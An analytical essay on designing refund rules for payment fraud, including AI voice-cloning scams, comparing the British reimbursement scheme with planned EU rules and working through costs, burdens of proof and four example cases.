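The rejection rate is a poor measure of how careful customers are. Firms told Frontier Economics that this ground is hard to use even when they believe a customer was careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground while others rejected none, and its customers were probably not that much more reckless. The rejection rate could also stay at 3% while customers became somewhat less careful, because ordinary carelessness does not disqualify them from a refund.

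Low awareness of the refund policy is a better reason to doubt that moral hazard has had much effect so far, since people can't be taking less care because of a refund they have never heard of. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and only half of the victims of authorised payment fraud tried to get their money back.

Low awareness of the policy also makes the first year a weak test of what happens later. Suppose that knowing about the policy made people 20% more likely to fall for a scam. With 24% awareness, the number of victims would rise by only about 5%, which would be hard to notice when losses fell by 21% for other reasons. If everyone knew about the policy, the number of victims would rise by 20%.

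Purchase scams are probably the best place to look for moral hazard, because buyers have time to think and can often avoid the risk by using a website's own payment system instead of a bank transfer. According to UK Finance, victims got back 78% of purchase-scam losses in 2025, up from 62% in 2024. Cases grew by 5% in 2025, compared with 34% in 2023, before the rule. Growth should have sped up if refunds had made buyers careless. The rise in total cases in 2026 could be an early sign of moral hazard, but it could equally be due to criminals placing more fake advertisements.

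The British figures cannot show whether knowing about the refund would influence someone as panicked as the father, because they do not compare people who knew about it with people who did not.

### How many claims are false

First-party fraud threatens a refund scheme more directly than carelessness does. British firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value, and 0.2% by number, because they concluded the customer was lying.

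These are only the cases firms could prove. Some firms told Frontier Economics they suspected first-party fraud had increased but lacked the evidence to reject the claims. A claimant does not have to produce the voice or video that supposedly deceived them, so a false story about an unrecorded phone call may be almost impossible to disprove.

PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud losses, roughly double the share a year earlier. This suggests that the problem can grow quickly. But the survey measures losses in dollars and probably describes mainly American institutions, so it does not show that British firms miss nine in ten false claims.

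The British scheme would not be a failure even if false claims were much more common than has been proven. Firms refunded £249.6 million in the year to March 2026. If 4.5% of that went to false claimants, the cost would be about £11 million, well below the estimated £73 million fall in fraud. False claims would matter more if organised groups learned to make them repeatedly.

Splitting refunds between the two banks should help to expose accomplices, but only if both banks are willing to investigate. Some smaller receiving firms complained to Frontier Economics that larger banks would rather refund a low-value claim than spend time investigating it.

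## How to write a loss rule for AI-enabled fraud, with four worked cases

A refund rule for fraud has to set out which frauds it covers, who pays the victim first, how careful the victim must have been, and who has to prove whether the victim was careful enough. It also needs limits on the refund, a way for the companies that pay to recover money from one another, and protection against false claims. Mistakes in most of these choices can later show up in the figures.

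### Which frauds the rule covers

A narrow rule costs less and is easier to justify. The planned EU refund covers losses to fraudsters who pose as the victim's own bank. The bank has at least some control over misuse of its phone numbers and websites, but none over who imitates a customer's daughter.

But criminals can adapt to a narrow rule. The Payment Systems Regulator considered leaving purchase or investment scams out of the British scheme and decided against it, partly because fraud might shift to the excluded types and customers might be confused. One fraud can also combine deceptions that the rule covers with ones it doesn't. If a caller poses as the daughter and then passes the father to a fake adviser on the bank's own number, the bank could argue that the first deception made him pay.

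Growth in frauds just outside a rule's coverage suggests that the rule is too narrow. One possible example is the takeover of WhatsApp accounts to ask the owner's family for money, which the planned EU refund would not cover. The Portugal Brief reports that Portuguese police warned in November 2026 that these takeovers had nearly tripled since September.

A deadline for claims limits coverage too. A short deadline spares banks from investigating payments after the evidence has gone. But Frontier Economics cites data from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, suggesting that people may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam. The British deadline is 13 months after the last payment, so some victims probably lose their right to a refund before they discover the fraud. The planned EU deadline is 18 months after the payment. If banks reject more and more claims as late,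 the deadline is probably too short.

### Should the refund depend on whether the fraudster used AI?

Limiting refunds to frauds that used AI would keep the cost down. It might also seem to direct the money to the people least able to protect themselves.

Suppose two fathers each lose €9,000, one to a cloned voice and the other to a human mimic on a bad line. Neither could tell from the voice that the caller was an impostor, so the reasons for a refund apply equally to both. They probably couldn't prove which of them had heard the clone, because neither recorded the call.

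The result would depend almost entirely on who had to prove whether the fraudster used AI. Hardly any victims of phone fraud would get a refund if they had to prove that the fraudster used it, but almost all would if banks had to prove that the fraudster did not. If using a chatbot to help write an email counted, the test would soon exclude very few cases.

It makes more sense to ask whether a reasonable check would have exposed the deception. The answer doesn't depend on the software, and the parties can usually find evidence for it, such as whether the customer had another number for the supposed caller, how much time there was to check, and what the bank's warning said.

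A call to the daughter would have exposed nearly any imitation of her voice, so a strict court judging in hindsight could leave every such victim with the loss. The court must therefore also decide whether it was reasonable to expect this person to make the check, given the effort involved, the amount at stake and what they knew about the risk. A finance department that pays new suppliers every week should know to call them. A father who has never heard of voice cloning may not think to call his daughter unless someone has told him to.

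A convincing fake can still count in the victim's favour, as it does in the EU's planned guidance on gross negligence. Banks should also record whether a fraud seems to have involved AI, because the figures would help regulators and a claim against a developer would need the evidence.

### Who pays first

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Payment services* (2026) summarises the case of a Polish bank customer who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the criminal took about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

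On 15 October 2026 the court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can then claim the money back if it proves gross negligence. It can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities. The court reasoned that if banks could refuse at the outset, customers would have to sue, with the cost and inconvenience that involves.

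Few customers or banks would sue over €700, so whoever has to start the lawsuit will often bear a small loss, whatever the law says about negligence. The bank can more easily go without the money during a dispute than the customer, who may need it for rent. But the bank can object that if it refunds first, a careless customer may have spent the money by the time the bank proves its case.

The planned EU regulation gives more weight to that objection. Article 56 of the text published by the Council of the EU lets a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding an unauthorised payment or refusing to. The bank must give the customer its reasons in writing.

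The British scheme for authorised payments also lets the bank assess a claim before paying it. This can be quick, as the Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms resolved 82% of claims within five days in the first quarter of 2026. If banks start holding many claims for longer and still refund most of them, the investigations are mainly delaying payment to genuine victims.

### What care the victim must show, and who must prove it

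British payment firms mostly wanted a stricter standard for customers than gross negligence. Some proposed that customers who skipped certain steps, such as confirming that the recipient was genuine, should get back only part of their money, or none. That would reward care, but it would also give banks grounds to dispute nearly every claim, because nearly every fraud victim failed to check something.

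A short, fixed list of duties reduces this problem. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment fraud reimbursement* (2023) explains the four British duties and states that banks may not add to them through their contracts. A customer who ignores a specific warning is not automatically grossly negligent, because the bank must consider how certain the warning was and how complex the scam was. Falling for the same trick repeatedly may be a sign of vulnerability rather than carelessness.

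In *PSR consultation on Authorised push payment scams*, the consumer group Which? still objected that the draft duties placed "very high expectations on consumers" and hardly mentioned what firms had to do.

The bank can usually prove what happened more easily than the victim can. It has the payment records and its own warnings, and can ask the receiving bank about the account, while the victim may have only a memory of a phone call. Banks can fairly reply that they did not hear the call. The EU text therefore requires the bank to ask the customer what happened before it finds gross negligence, but the bank may not treat the customer's silence alone as proof of it.

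When complaints to an ombudsman often succeed, banks are probably refusing too many valid claims. Under Britain's earlier voluntary code, the ombudsman sided with the customer in 73% of authorised-fraud cases in 2020/21 and 50% in 2021/22. Under the present rule, Frontier Economics found that complaints were 1% to 2% of claims at most firms but 4% to 13% at four firms that had stayed outside the code. Differences this large suggest that a victim's chances still depend on the bank. But if no bank ever rejected a claim for carelessness, the duty of care would have little effect.

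### The excess and the cap

An excess gives customers a reason to be careful and keeps very small claims out of the system. A fixed excess of €100 is easy to understand, but the customer bears all of a €90 loss and only about 1% of a €9,000 one. With a 10% excess, the customer bears €9 of the smaller loss and €900 of the larger. This gives people more reason to check large payments, but someone who loses €80,000 bears €8,000 of it.

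The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) describes how the regulator consulted on both types and on a percentage with an upper limit. Those who preferred a fixed excess suggested amounts between £5 and £250, while consumer groups strongly opposed any excess. The regulator chose a maximum of £100 and let each bank charge less. Most respondents had objected to that freedom, many because competition might push the excess to zero. British banks now often waive it on larger refunds. That helps their customers, but if every bank did the same, the excess could no longer encourage care.

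A cap on refunds protects small payment firms from a single enormous claim, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) also meant its cap to reduce moral hazard. But a cap leaves victims with the part of the loss most likely to ruin them. It also weakens the bank's incentive to check the largest payments, because a bank with an €85,000 cap risks no more on a €300,000 payment than on an €85,000 one. American law on stolen cards, which Levitin defends, instead caps the cardholder's share of the loss.

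The cap is probably too low if a growing share of losses is above it. In Britain that share is still small. On average, firms that belonged to the old code chose to refund 37% of the value of claims above the cap, but some refunded nothing and others nearly everything.

### How the payers recover from one another

A fixed split between the two banks, as in Britain, is easy to apply and gives both a reason to prevent fraud. However, a bank that did everything right pays as much as one that opened an account for a criminal who used forged papers. Dividing the loss by fault would be fairer but would require investigating each case.

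The planned EU regulation bases liability between banks on fault, and partly avoids long investigations by making some faults easy to prove. Both banks must run fraud monitoring on every payment. If the father's bank cannot show him that both did so, it must refund him, even if he was grossly negligent. It can then recover the money from the receiving bank if that bank was responsible. This rule applies to a bank that did no monitoring, but not to one that monitored poorly.

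A receiving bank must send back suspicious money only if it has strong, consistent and undisputed evidence of fraud. The EU set this threshold high so that banks would not turn away customers at the slightest suspicion.

A rule that charges other industries needs a way to measure their share. Frontier Economics cites figures showing that 69% of British authorised-fraud cases begin on online platforms, but those cases make up only 30% of the money lost. Calls and texts account for 12% of cases and 31% of losses. A levy per case would therefore charge platforms almost six times as much as phone companies, while a levy based on losses would charge the two about the same. Neither measure shows which company could have stopped a particular fraud.

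The companies have to divide most of the loss among themselves, because British sending banks recovered stolen money worth only 16% of the value of eligible claims. If disputes over the split start to cost a large part of the amount being divided, a cruder split would be better. If fraud keeps growing on services that pay nothing, the split probably leaves out a company that could help prevent it.

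### Screening out false claims

Requiring a police report deters some liars, because they would have to lie to the police as well as the bank. The planned EU refund for bank impersonation requires one. The British regulator worried that making victims go to the police first would use up time when their bank might still recover the money, so it lets the bank ask for a report only after the customer has claimed. A customer who refuses doesn't automatically lose the refund, since some victims are afraid to report.

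Banks can also look for connections between the claimant and the account that received the money. This burdens honest victims less than long questionnaires do, but requires banks to share data. Several claims that lead to the same few accounts, or that describe a customer's vulnerability in identical words, would justify a closer look. One British firm feared that claims companies would coach customers to say they were vulnerable.

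Screening is too harsh if genuine victims give up on their claims, or if banks start screening customers instead of claims. Before the rule took effect, British firms warned that banks might close the accounts of customers who seemed likely to fall for fraud. A regulator should therefore track account closures among past victims as well as the number of false claims.

### What a call-back is worth

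Suppose that one large payment in 5,000 is fraudulent and the average fraud costs €8,000. Suppose also that calling the supposed payee, or the person who supposedly requested the payment, on a known number before each payment costs €3 and stops 80% of frauds. The assumed fraud rate is plausible. If fraudulent and genuine payments are the same size on average, it means €200 of fraud per €1 million paid, slightly above the British rate before the refund rule.

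The expected loss on each payment is €8,000 / 5,000 = €1.60. A call prevents 80% of that, or €1.28, so checking every payment costs more than twice what it saves.

Now suppose a bank can pick out 2% of payments that contain 70% of the frauds. The fraud rate among those payments is 70% / 2% = 35 times the overall rate, or about one in 143. Each call then saves 35 × €1.28 = €44.80 and still costs €3. The table shows the totals for a million payments, which include 200 frauds.

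| Who gets a call-back | Cost of calls | Remaining fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €1,600,000 | €1,600,000 |
| Every payment | €3,000,000 | €320,000 | €3,320,000 |
| The 2% with 70% of the frauds | €60,000 | €704,000 | €764,000 |
| A poorly chosen 2% with 10% of the frauds | €60,000 | €1,472,000 | €1,532,000 |

The cheapest cost avoider here is the party that knows which payments to check, even if someone else makes the phone call. The bank can spot the suspicious payment but usually can't call the daughter, so the cheapest precaution is for the bank to hold the payment and tell the father to call her. This supports making the bank bear the loss unless it gave him that warning and enough time to call, and he was grossly negligent in ignoring it.

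Customers sometimes know more than the bank. If one in 100 unexpected requests for money is fake, a call about each one saves €64 on average, more than the bank's selection does. But this works only for customers who recognise the situation as risky.

If the bank selects badly, the calls can still save more than they cost, but they stop few frauds. When the chosen 2% contains only 10% of the frauds, each call saves an average of €6.40, but the bank stops 16 of the 200 frauds. If the chosen 2% contains less than about 4.7% of the frauds, the calls cost more than they save.

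Delays make poor selection more harmful. Even with good selection, 19,860 of the 20,000 payments the bank holds are genuine. If each delay costs a customer €10, the delays add about €199,000 to the cost of the checks, which are still clearly worthwhile. With poor selection, the delays turn a gain of €68,000 into a loss of about €132,000. The bank is then no longer the cheapest cost avoider, and perhaps nobody is. The best remaining reason to make the bank pay is that it can spread the loss by adding €1.60 to the price of each large payment.

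Firms can improve how they select payments to check, though. Some British firms told Frontier Economics that they had replaced simple limits on the amount with checks based on the type of scam and the customer's risk. A rule-maker who wants call-backs must also allow time for them. The EU requires instant transfers to arrive within ten seconds. Under the new text, banks have to decide from their own data whether to refuse a suspicious transfer, and do not have to contact the customer about it.

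### Four cases

The table applies the six conditions for leaving a loss with the recipient to four invented cases.

| Condition | Shop takes a fake €50 note | Parent sends €9,000 after a cloned-voice call | Company pays €1 million on a false executive instruction | Retailer refunds €80 on an AI-made photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient can check first | Yes | Yes, by calling the child | Yes, by calling the executive | Yes, by asking for the goods back |
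| Checking is cheap for the stake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if enough claims are false |
| The loss is small and bounded | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The recipient can learn and spread losses | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| A refund would reward the forger | Yes | Only through a false claim | Only through a false claim | Yes, if the retailer pays it |
| The issuer has reasons to improve security | Yes | No issuer | Yes, the company itself | No issuer |

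The next table shows who would pay under three rules. Under the shared rule, the recipient bears the first €100, and the sending and receiving banks split the rest equally, up to €85,000 between them. (For the note and the photograph, "bank" means the business's own bank.)

| Case | Recipient bears all | Bank refunds | Loss shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake note | Shop: €50 | Bank: €50 | Shop: €50 |
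| Cloned voice | Parent: €9,000 | Parent's bank: €9,000 | Parent: €100; each bank: €4,450 |
| False executive | Company: €1,000,000 | Company's bank: €1,000,000 | Company: €915,000; each bank: €42,500 |
| AI-made photograph | Retailer: €80 | Bank: €80 | Retailer: €80 |

The shop should bear the loss on the note, since a refund would reward counterfeiters. The shared rule gives the same result because the loss is smaller than the excess.

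The parent meets the first two conditions only in theory, because a parent in a panic may not think of calling, and fails the next two. The shared rule suits this case best, because it leaves the parent a small reason to be careful and gives both banks a reason to look for the fraud.

The company is in a different position, even if the fake is equally good, because it can decide how its executives give instructions, much as a central bank decides how to design its notes. If it announces that no request by phone or video is valid until someone calls back on a listed number, a perfect clone of the chief executive is not enough to get the money. The company should therefore normally bear the loss. The main objection is that losing €1 million could bankrupt a company that its bank could easily have warned. If the money went to an account that the bank already knew was suspicious, the bank should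 pay a share of the loss that reflects its fault, and the €85,000 cap should not apply.

A very small business may have no finance department to design such a procedure. Britain's old voluntary code let a bank refuse a refund if a small business or charity had ignored its own approval procedures and following them would have prevented the scam. That is a reasonable compromise, but it could discourage businesses from adopting procedures. A rule could avoid this by requiring every business to make one simple call-back.

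The retailer should bear the €80 loss. No bank saw the photograph, and the refund went to the person the retailer meant to pay. If a return again costs €6, requiring one is worthwhile when more than 7.5% of these claims are false. The retailer can estimate that rate by requiring returns for a random sample of claims, and can change its policy the same week. If a marketplace approved the refund, it should bear the loss instead of the seller.
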